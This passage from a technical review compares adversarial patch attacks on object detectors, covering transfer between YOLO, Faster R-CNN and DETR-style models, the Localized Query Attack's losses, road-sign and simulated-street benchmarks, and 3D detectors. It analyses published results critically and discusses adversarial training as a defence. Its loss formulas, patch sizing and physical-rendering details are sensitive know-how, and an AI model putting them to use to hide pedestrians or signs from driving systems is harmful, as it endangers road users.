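The two studies differ in too many ways to settle which direction of transfer is easier. Huang and colleagues used an older DETR-style detector, covered far more of each person, and included among their victim detectors YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, which are easier to fool than most newer YOLO models. Their figures also conflict. In the transfer matrix, patterns from YOLO models succeeded against Faster R-CNN in only 3.8% to 29.9% of cases, but elsewhere in the paper a pattern from YOLOv2 reached 79.2%. A plain white texture reached 5.5%, so the lowest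 figure in the matrix amounts to no transfer.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer between YOLO and Faster R-CNN in both directions. Poor transfer between them with another attack method would still show that a patch can fail without a change of detector family. But it wouldn't measure how different the two architectures are, because transfer evidently depends on the attack method as well as the pair of detectors.

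### YOLO models without NMS or with attention

Huang and colleagues also tested patterns made on YOLOv2 against the smallest versions of three newer YOLO models, including YOLOv10, which works without NMS, and YOLOv12, which has attention layers in its backbone. The table gives recall, the share of people the detector still found.

| Victim | Seven earlier attacks | AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 82.9% to 98.3% | 63.8% |
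| YOLOv10n (no NMS) | 85.9% to 97.7% | 67.1% |
| YOLOv12n (attention) | 92.6% to 98.3% | 92.4% |

AdvSerial beat the best earlier attack by about 19 points on both YOLOv8n and YOLOv10n. These results don't support Huang and colleagues' suggestion that its advantage grows on YOLOv10n because that detector has no NMS.

YOLOv12n was much harder to fool, and attention is one possible reason. But YOLOv12n also differs from the other two detectors in its training and the rest of its design, and all the patterns were made on YOLOv2, a far older detector. A pattern made on a detector more like YOLOv12n might work better.

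Training the surrogate to resist patches can also make patches made on it transfer better. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) trained a patch on YOLOv10, retrained the detector to resist it, made a new patch on the hardened detector and repeated the cycle. Patches from later rounds transferred better to other YOLO detectors than those from the first round. The experiment did not test the patches on a DETR-style detector, and a limited search found no patch transfer test on RF-DETR.

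### The Localized Query Attack

*Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* presents LQA, a method for making patches on the original DETR that also work on its descendants. LQA combines the encoder and decoder losses described in the section on white-box experiments.

The encoder loss is

$$L_{En} = -\sum_{j} \sum_{i} a\big(x_j^{adv},\, x_i^{obj}\big)$$

where $x_j^{adv}$ is a token under the patch, $x_i^{obj}$ is a token inside the box of the person who carries it, and $a$ is the attention score between them. Minimising this loss strengthens the link between the patch and the rest of the person.

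The decoder loss targets the residual, which is the content an object query already holds before cross-attention adds information from the image. The LQA paper reports that the output of cross-attention becomes more similar to the residual in later layers, so the image, and therefore the patch, has less effect on the result.

They compute a joint attention matrix $J$, which splits each query's output into shares from the image tokens and from the residual. The loss is

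$$L_{De} = \log \sum_{n} J_{n,\mathrm{res}}$$

where $J_{n,\mathrm{res}}$ is the residual's share for query $n$. Suppose the residual supplies 80% of a query's output, the patch 5% and the rest of the image 15%. If the residual's share falls to 50% and the image tokens keep their proportions, the patch's share rises to 12.5%.

The share for the rest of the image also rises, from 15% to 37.5%. The paper's abstract describes weakening the ordinary image tokens as well, but this formula lowers only the residual. The method doesn't raise the patch's share directly because each query responds mainly to its own part of the image, and queries are hard to match to patch tokens.

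A third loss pushes predictions towards "background", and a fourth keeps the patch smooth. The first three receive weights that change during training:

$$\lambda_k(t) = 10\, \frac{e^{w_k(t-1)}}{\sum_m e^{w_m(t-1)}}, \qquad w_k(t-1) = \frac{L_k(t-1)}{L_k(t-2)}$$

A positive loss that falls slowly gets more weight than one that falls quickly. With ratios $w_k$ of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, the weights would be about 3.7, 3.3 and 3.0. The encoder loss is negative as written, so it instead gets more weight when it is improving.

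### Results on five DETR variants

The developers trained the patch on the Inria training images and tested it on people in Inria and COCO. They scaled it to 0.13 times the height of each person's box. For the 250-pixel-tall person in the earlier example, it would cover about 4% of the box, less than a fifth of the area that Bayer and colleagues covered.

Of the five victim detectors, Anchor-DETR computes attention separately along rows and columns, Conditional DETR changes the cross-attention, and DAB-DETR uses adjustable boxes as object queries. Deformable DETR and DINO both use deformable attention. The table gives each victim's clean AP50 for the class "person" and the number of points it lost. The plain patch uses only the background loss and data augmentation.

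| Victim | Inria, clean | Lost, plain patch | Lost, LQA | COCO, clean | Lost, plain patch | Lost, LQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor-DETR | 80.87 | 32.74 | 64.38 | 63.62 | 24.90 | 47.95 |
| DAB-DETR | 79.81 | 26.35 | 60.37 | 64.83 | 25.06 | 43.35 |
| Conditional DETR | 75.04 | 38.29 | 68.53 | 51.07 | 21.14 | 36.08 |
| Deformable DETR | 81.19 | 36.48 | 56.62 | 65.64 | 25.10 | 37.93 |
| DINO | 84.98 | 16.68 | 38.45 | 64.89 | 21.22 | 30.81 |
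| Average | 80.38 | 30.11 | 57.67 | 62.01 | 23.48 | 39.22 |

On Inria, LQA removed 27.56 points more than the plain patch. The paper reports a gain of 10.34 points on COCO, based on an average loss of 33.82, but the five losses in its table average 39.22, which makes the gain 15.74 points.

Conditional DETR kept only 6.5 of its 75 points on Inria, while DINO kept 46.5 of its 85. DINO's better result could come from its deformable attention, its different training or its backbone, since it was the only victim with a Swin backbone instead of a ResNet-50. Deformable DETR has a ResNet-50 and kept 24.6 points, which suggests that deformable attention doesn't fully explain DINO's result.

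Attacks designed for transformers did not always transfer better. On Inria, T-SEA removed 37.27 points on average, and Patch-Fool, which is designed to attract attention from everywhere in the image, removed 35.76. The strongest earlier method, GNS, which rescales gradients during training, removed 39.29.

Most of LQA's gain came from the encoder loss. Adding this loss to the plain patch raised the average damage on Inria from 30.11 to 51.98 points, while adding only the decoder loss raised it to 34.41. The encoder loss also raised the damage on the two victims with deformable attention, by 12.8 points on Deformable DETR and 16.9 on DINO. Their encoders have no shared keys, so the patch can't have worked there simply by matching many queries, as it might on DETR. Training the patch to resemble the rest of the person in DETR's attention may also have produced features that confuse other detectors.

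When the first three losses each had a weight of 1, the average damage was 38.41 points, about 19 fewer than with the changing weights. But the changing weights always add up to 10, not 3, while the smoothness loss appears to keep a weight of 1. The attack with changing weights was therefore freer to produce a rough pattern, which may explain some of its advantage, rather than a better balance between the losses.

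The results leave out the score on DETR itself, so they don't show how much of the patch's effect is lost in transfer. LQA is evidence that DETR-style detectors share weaknesses, but the results include no tests on convolutional detectors, so they don't show whether Faster R-CNN or YOLO shares those weaknesses.

*Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* includes a physical test in which the patch was displayed on a tablet and filmed with a phone. The test used Anchor-DETR and Deformable DETR with a confidence threshold of 0.7. The paper shows frames from seconds 1, 4, 9 and 12 and links to a video, but seems to give no success rate. It reports that lighting, viewing angle and the material used to display the patch strongly affected the outcome. A patch on a bright screen may therefore behave quite differently from one printed on paper.

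### Whole-image perturbations from DETR to Faster R-CNN

The most detailed numbers for transfer from DETR to a convolutional detector come from attacks that change the whole image slightly, so they are only indirect evidence about patches. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* measures transfer by comparing the victim's loss with the surrogate's:

$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{\text{AP points lost by the victim}}{\text{AP points lost by the surrogate}}$$

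Both losses are measured on the same images, attacked with the surrogate's gradients. A rate of 100% means the victim lost as many points as the surrogate.

The table gives the rates for perturbations made on DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone. FGSM changes the image in one step along the gradient, PGD takes several smaller steps, and C&W searches for a small change that still causes errors. The attack in the last row was designed for DETR and also uses the losses from its intermediate decoder layers.

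| Attack | DETR DC5-R50, COCO | DETR R101, COCO | DETR DC5-R101, COCO | Faster R-CNN, COCO | Faster R-CNN, KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.8% | 71.8% | 65.3% | 66.9% | 84.1% |
| PGD | 109.0% | 106.2% | 109.3% | 54.8% | 77.6% |
| C&W | 99.1% | 89.5% | 80.0% | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Attack designed for DETR | 99.5% | 95.8% | 87.1% | 43.5% | not tested |

The PGD perturbations did slightly more damage to the other DETR models than to the one that produced them. With the three standard attacks, Faster R-CNN lost more than half as many points as DETR, although the paper calls the transfer to Faster R-CNN limited. The attack designed for DETR had the lowest transfer rate, as expected if part of its effect depends on the decoder.

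An attack can have a high transfer rate and still do little damage. FGSM had the highest rate on Faster R-CNN in the COCO tests above, but DETR lost only 12.7 points to it, so Faster R-CNN lost about 8.5. PGD's lower rate corresponds to a loss of about 17.8 points on Faster R-CNN.

The transfer rate also depends on the detectors' clean scores. On KITTI, FGSM perturbations made on DETR DC5-R50 had a rate of 105.9% on Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN lost about a third of its clean score of 55.3 AP, while DETR lost half of its 35.2 AP, so the rate alone makes the convolutional detector seem weaker than DETR even though it lost a smaller share of its score.

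These tests transferred perturbations only from DETR to Faster R-CNN, so they can't show whether transfer works better in one direction than the other. Both detectors had convolutional backbones, and the Faster R-CNN used a ResNet-50, as did the DETR in the table. The perturbations may have transferred largely through features the two backbones shared.

### What the two families have in common

Patches trained on YOLO models and Faster R-CNN also degrade RT-DETR's performance, although their training did not involve object queries or target attention. Some of the weakness must therefore lie in features that both convolutional and transformer-based detectors use to recognise people. The backbone is a likely source, since RT-DETR, DETR and Deformable DETR normally begin with convolutional layers.

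Shared training data may also explain why patches transfer between detectors. Almost all the detectors in these tests were trained on COCO to detect people. Bayer and colleagues cite an experiment by Staff and colleagues in which attacks transferred better between detectors when their training sets overlapped more. A patch could therefore exploit a pattern that two detectors learned from the same photographs, even if their architectures differed greatly. None of the patch tests separates this explanation from the one based on the backbone.

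The patches and patterns in these tests also lay on the people they were meant to hide. Their success doesn't show that a patch placed away from its target, such as the corner patch that Attention-Fool trained on DETR, would transfer to a convolutional detector. The part of its effect that depends on attracting attention should be lost, because a convolutional detector has no attention keys to match.

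*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* suggests running different detectors together as a defence. Pairing RT-DETRv2 with YOLO11 may help less than you would expect from their different designs, since the patches Cao and colleagues tested harmed both about equally. The benefit would depend on whether a patch hides the same people from both detectors, which average scores cannot show.

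## Tests in simulated and photographed road scenes

In most of the experiments so far, researchers pasted a flat patch onto a digital image at full brightness and at a size they chose. A patch on a real road sign is usually tilted, takes on the light of the scene and shrinks as the camera moves away. If a camera has a horizontal field of view $\theta$ and produces images $N$ pixels wide, a patch of real width $W$ that faces it from a distance $d$ has a width in pixels of

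$$w = \frac{N W}{2 d \tan(\theta/2)}$$

With a 60-degree view and images 1,333 pixels wide, a 25-centimetre patch is about 29 pixels wide at 10 metres and 14 pixels wide at 20 metres. At 20 metres, an attacker would need a board about 1.1 metres wide to match the 64-pixel corner patches that Lovisotto and colleagues used on DETR.

### How REAP renders a patch

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *REAP*, collected 14,651 traffic signs from 8,433 street photographs in the Mapillary Vistas dataset. For each sign, they estimated how a patch stuck to it would look in its photograph.

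The geometric step starts from the sign's outline, which the dataset provides. A program fits an ellipse or a polygon to the outline and picks four reference points, such as the corners of a rectangular sign. It then computes the perspective transform that maps a front view of the sign onto those points. Triangular signs have only three corners, so they get a simpler affine transform. The researchers checked every annotation by hand.

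The lighting step changes each pixel value $P$ of the patch to $\alpha P + \beta$, where $\beta$ is the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the real sign and $\alpha$ is the difference between the 80th and the 20th percentile. If the 20th percentile is 0.2 and the 80th is 0.6 on a shaded sign, a patch that uses the full range from 0 to 1 shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.6 and loses 60% of its contrast. Both steps are differentiable, so an attacker can optimise the patch through them.

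Hingun and colleagues checked the rendering by photographing 11 signs in four scenes, with and without a real patch. The average error at the corners of the patch was 1.13 with the perspective transform and 1.72 with only shifting and scaling. The best lighting method had an average error of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. This test did not measure how a detector responded to the patches.

Lighting affected the attack more than perspective did. The appendix to *REAP* reports that Faster R-CNN's mAP under attack was 53.2 with the full rendering, 49.9 when shifting and scaling replaced the perspective transform, and 39.3 without the lighting step. YOLOF, a single-stage convolutional detector, scored 47.4, 46.0 and 30.6 under the same conditions. Tests that paste patches at full contrast therefore probably overstate the danger.

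### Faster R-CNN, YOLOF and DINO on road signs

Hingun and colleagues used two white-box attacks. RP2 optimises the patch to make the detector misclassify the sign, while a version of DPatch maximises the detector's whole training loss. Each patch had to work on all signs of one class. The main benchmark has 100 classes, and the attacker trains on five photographs per class. A simpler version, REAP-S, has 11 classes based on shape and size, with 50 photographs each.

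The small patch measures 10 by 10 inches, the medium one measures 10 by 20, and the large attack uses two medium patches. These cover about 9%, 19% and 37% of a 36-inch stop sign. An attack succeeds if the detector finds the clean sign but misses or mislabels the patched one. For DPatch, the table gives success rates on REAP-S and mAP on the main benchmark.

| Detector | Success, small | Success, medium | Success, large | mAP, no patch | mAP, small | mAP, large |
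|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 39.2% | 56.1% | 82.0% | 72.9 | 59.4 | 18.2 |
| YOLOF | 38.9% | 52.8% | 86.1% | 54.8 | 43.5 | 19.4 |
| DINO | 28.0% | 38.4% | 83.5% | 68.2 | 60.4 | 39.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 5.1% | 23.5% | 53.6% | 73.3 | 71.8 | 56.3 |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 12.7% | 34.7% | 64.3% | 55.0 | 54.7 | 34.1 |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.3% | 74.2 | 80.6 | 77.8 |

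With ordinary training, DINO resisted small and medium patches better than the convolutional detectors. Under the large attack, it kept 58% of its clean mAP, while YOLOF kept 35% and Faster R-CNN 25%. In the tests on pedestrians, by contrast, DN-DETR and DDETR did worst.

The advantage depends on the measure, however. At a fixed confidence threshold on the main benchmark, the small patch raised the share of signs DINO missed from 14.1% to 32.0%. That is an increase of 17.9 percentage points, compared with 11.1 for Faster R-CNN and 15.2 for YOLOF. DINO may have scored many patched signs below the threshold but still above its false detections, which would protect its mAP.

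Which detector best resists the patch also depends on the sign's shape. The small patch succeeded on 2.0% of octagonal signs against DINO, compared with 27.7% against Faster R-CNN and 18.6% against YOLOF. On square signs, DINO was the most vulnerable, with the patch succeeding on 92.3%, compared with 80.1% for Faster R-CNN and 65.6% for YOLOF. Some successes in REAP-S may be harmless confusions between two sizes of the same shape, because small and large diamonds count as different classes.

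All three detectors were trained on the same sign photographs at the same resolution, but DINO had a Swin-Tiny backbone pretrained on ImageNet-22k, while Faster R-CNN and YOLOF had a ResNet-50 pretrained on the smaller ImageNet-1k. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the query decoder from that of the backbone. The attacks were generic, with no loss aimed at DINO's sampling points. Choosing the stronger of RP2 and DPatch for each detector, and the better of two optimisers, raises the small patch's success rate to 41.2% on Faster R-CNN, 48.0% on YOLOF and 31.6% on DINO. DINO's ranking therefore doesn't depend on DPatch alone.

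For comparison, Hingun and colleagues attacked drawings of signs pasted onto random backgrounds. The small patch succeeded in 73.1% of cases on Faster R-CNN, 88.6% on YOLOF and 56.9% on DINO. YOLOF looked much more vulnerable than Faster R-CNN in this test, although the two were almost equal on the real photographs. A ranking of detectors from simple pasted images may therefore not hold on the road.

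### What adversarial training changed

After adversarial training, DINO's mAP was higher on signs with a small patch (80.6) than on clean ones (74.2). Hingun and colleagues suspect the detector overfitted to some of the patches. It may have learned that a patch usually marks a sign. PBCAT's random patches were meant to prevent this kind of shortcut.

The detectors remained largely robust to further attacks. When the attacker could make a new patch for every sign, the success rate on REAP-S rose to 16.0% for the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN and 28.2% for YOLOF, but only 2.7% for DINO. These attacks ran for 100 steps instead of the usual 1,000, so stronger ones might exist.

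When a patch covered the whole sign, the attack succeeded on 66% of the signs that this DINO had detected, compared with more than 99% for each of the other five models. The appendix to *REAP* suggests that the detector recognised the remaining signs by shape, which is often enough to identify the class in REAP-S. With 100 classes, shape is less useful for identifying the class, and the attack's success rate rose to 78%. Hingun and colleagues call for more research before anyone relies on this apparent robustness.

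### PADetBench's simulated streets

A simulator can hold everything constant except the adversarial pattern. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used CARLA, a driving simulator, to apply ready-made patterns to vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs. The main tests used 7,200 generated images per attack, covering three objects, ten kinds of weather, 16 viewing directions, five distances and three places. The revised benchmark includes 23 attacks and 48 detectors trained on COCO, with clean objects and random noise as controls.

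The main measure of success is the relative loss of recall:

$$\text{success rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{recall with the pattern}}{\text{recall without it}}$$

Attacks on vehicles lowered average recall by up to 50%, and a camouflage called ACTIVE had success rates above 70%. For people, recall fell by less than 20%. Some success rates for people were negative, meaning that a detector found more people with the pattern than without it.

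The table lists the main detectors in the benchmark. Their backbones and training lengths come from the configuration files in the first version of *PADetBench*, and the last column is based on the paper's description of the results.

| Detector | Backbone | Training epochs | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 12 | not among the strongest |
| RetinaNet with EfficientNet | EfficientNet-B3 | 12 | strong |
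| RTMDet | convolutional | 300 | strong |
| YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 | convolutional | 300 and 500 | strong |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 150 | not among the strongest |
| DAB-DETR | ResNet-50 | 50 | not among the strongest |
| DINO | ResNet-50 | 12 | not among the strongest |
| DDQ (a DETR variant) | ResNet-50 | 12 | strong |
| Co-DETR | not tested | – | – |
| ViTDet | not tested | – | – |

Lian and colleagues list six DETR-style models under "transformer" backbones, but all six use a convolutional backbone, ResNet-50. Only two detectors in the benchmark have transformer backbones, and both have a conventional RetinaNet head.

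Attention doesn't fully explain why DDQ was robust. The first version of *PADetBench* suggests that attention made DDQ robust by capturing relationships across the whole image, but DETR and DINO also use attention, and neither was unusually robust. DINO had the same backbone and training length as DDQ. Long training doesn't fully explain the results either, since EfficientNet did well after 12 epochs.

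The ranking may mainly reflect how well the patterns transfer between models, because they were made on models other than the ones tested. Thys and colleagues, for example, made their patch on YOLOv2. Two of the vehicle patterns were designed to fool depth estimation, and two of the person patterns targeted re-identification and tracking systems instead of object detectors. Lian and colleagues attribute the weak results against newer detectors partly to the age of the models used to develop the attacks. DDQ might be far more vulnerable to a white-box patch made on DDQ itself.

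Many of the vehicle patterns also cover most of the car's surface, so their success says little about small patches.

### Detectors that locate objects in 3D

A car needs to know where an object is in space, not just where it appears in an image. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (2023), Xie, Li and colleagues attacked detectors that estimate 3D boxes around objects using images from the six car-mounted cameras in the nuScenes dataset.

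FCOS3D and PGD-Det extend the convolutional detector FCOS and process each camera image separately. BEVDet and BEVDepth estimate the depth of each pixel and project the image features onto a top-down map. The other three detectors use learned queries. DETR3D projects each query's 3D position into the camera images and samples the features there. In BEVFormer, each query represents a location on a map and samples image features near that location. PETR adds 3D position information to the image tokens, and every query attends to the tokens from all six cameras.

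Xie and colleagues digitally placed a patch at the centre of each object and scaled it to the object's size in the image, so it shrank with distance. They did not adjust it for lighting or viewing angle. One attack targeted the predicted class, and another targeted the predicted position, orientation and speed. The table gives mAP on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over several patch sizes.

| Detector | Method | Clean | Class attack | Position attack |
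|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | convolutional, separate cameras | 32.1 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| PGD-Det | convolutional, separate cameras | 33.6 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| BEVDet, ResNet-101 | estimated depth | 30.2 | 4.0 | 10.9 |
| BEVDepth, ResNet-101 | estimated depth | 33.8 | 5.8 | 14.1 |
| PETR, ResNet-50 | queries, dense attention | 31.7 | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| DETR3D | queries, sampled features | 34.7 | 6.6 | 16.6 |
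| BEVFormer-Base, single frame | queries, sampled features | 34.6 | 7.1 | 15.6 |

Query-based detectors had both the best and the worst scores under the class attack. DETR3D and BEVFormer also did best under the position attack, whereas PETR did only slightly better than FCOS3D. PETR's weakness fits the concern about dense attention, but its backbone and image size also differ from those of the other two query-based detectors. With a larger backbone, VoVNet, PETR still fell from a clean mAP of 40.4 to 5.1 under the class attack.

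The clean scores come from the full validation set and the attacked scores from a much smaller subset, so the proportional losses are approximate. Each patch also covered part of its target, and the results include no plain patch as a control to measure the effect of that covering alone.

Xie and colleagues used random noise as a control when they tested universal patches. PETR's mAP was 25.2 with a noise patch, 12.4 with a patch trained on PETR itself, and 6.8 with a patch trained on FCOS3D. As with RT-DETR, the patch from a convolutional detector did more damage than the one trained on the victim. The FCOS3D patch was much weaker against DETR3D, where mAP fell from 30.1 with noise to 22.7, and against BEVFormer, where it fell from 28.2 to 22.1. All three victims use object queries, so queries alone don't determine whether such a patch transfers.

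Some detectors combine several frames of a road scene. When Xie and colleagues attacked only the current frame, clean information from the previous frame helped. Under the class attack, BEVDepth with a ResNet-50 scored 6.0 mAP without the previous frame and 9.6 with it. But a real patch stays in view across frames. When every frame contained patches, BEVFormer-Base scored 7.7 with information from earlier frames and 7.1 without it, although this information raised its clean score from 34.6 to 41.7.

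The published results don't show whether a patch in one camera's view affected detections in another's. The effect may depend on the architecture. In PETR, every query attends to features from all the cameras, so a patch in the front camera's view can affect even a query for a car behind the vehicle. In DETR3D, a patch directly affects only queries that read features near it, though those queries can then influence others. The views of the six nuScenes cameras barely overlap, unlike those in MVDeTr, so when a patch hides an object from one camera, the other cameras usually don't have that object in view.

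### Printed patches away from their targets

In their main tests, Hingun, Lian, Xie and their colleagues put the patch on the object it was meant to hide. The evidence on printed patches placed away from the object comes mainly from convolutional detectors, such as YOLOv3 in the webcam demonstration from *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*.

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) describes a larger outdoor test against Faster R-CNN. The experimenters attached printed patches to a Jeep, placed others on the ground along its route and filmed from a drone. They expected the detector to report false objects inside the patches and miss real ones nearby, as it had in their digital tests, but the patches failed completely.

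*APRICOT* (2019) provides photographs of printed patches at many places in real scenes. Each patch was trained to make a detector report a chosen class, with random changes in position, size and rotation during training so that it would work from different viewpoints. Running a DETR-style detector on these photographs would be a transfer test, because the patches are older than DETR.

A brief search found no test of a printed remote patch against a DETR-style detector in a real scene. LQA's tablet demonstration used a patch designed to lie on its target, and PatchBandit's pilot with printed patches tested only YOLOv5. The per-image corner patches for DETR would need retraining before printing, because a moving car's camera captures a different image in every frame.

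REAP could provide an inexpensive first test. Its photographs contain an average of 1.7 annotated signs, so an experimenter could render a patch on one sign and check whether DINO and Faster R-CNN still detect any others in the same photograph.
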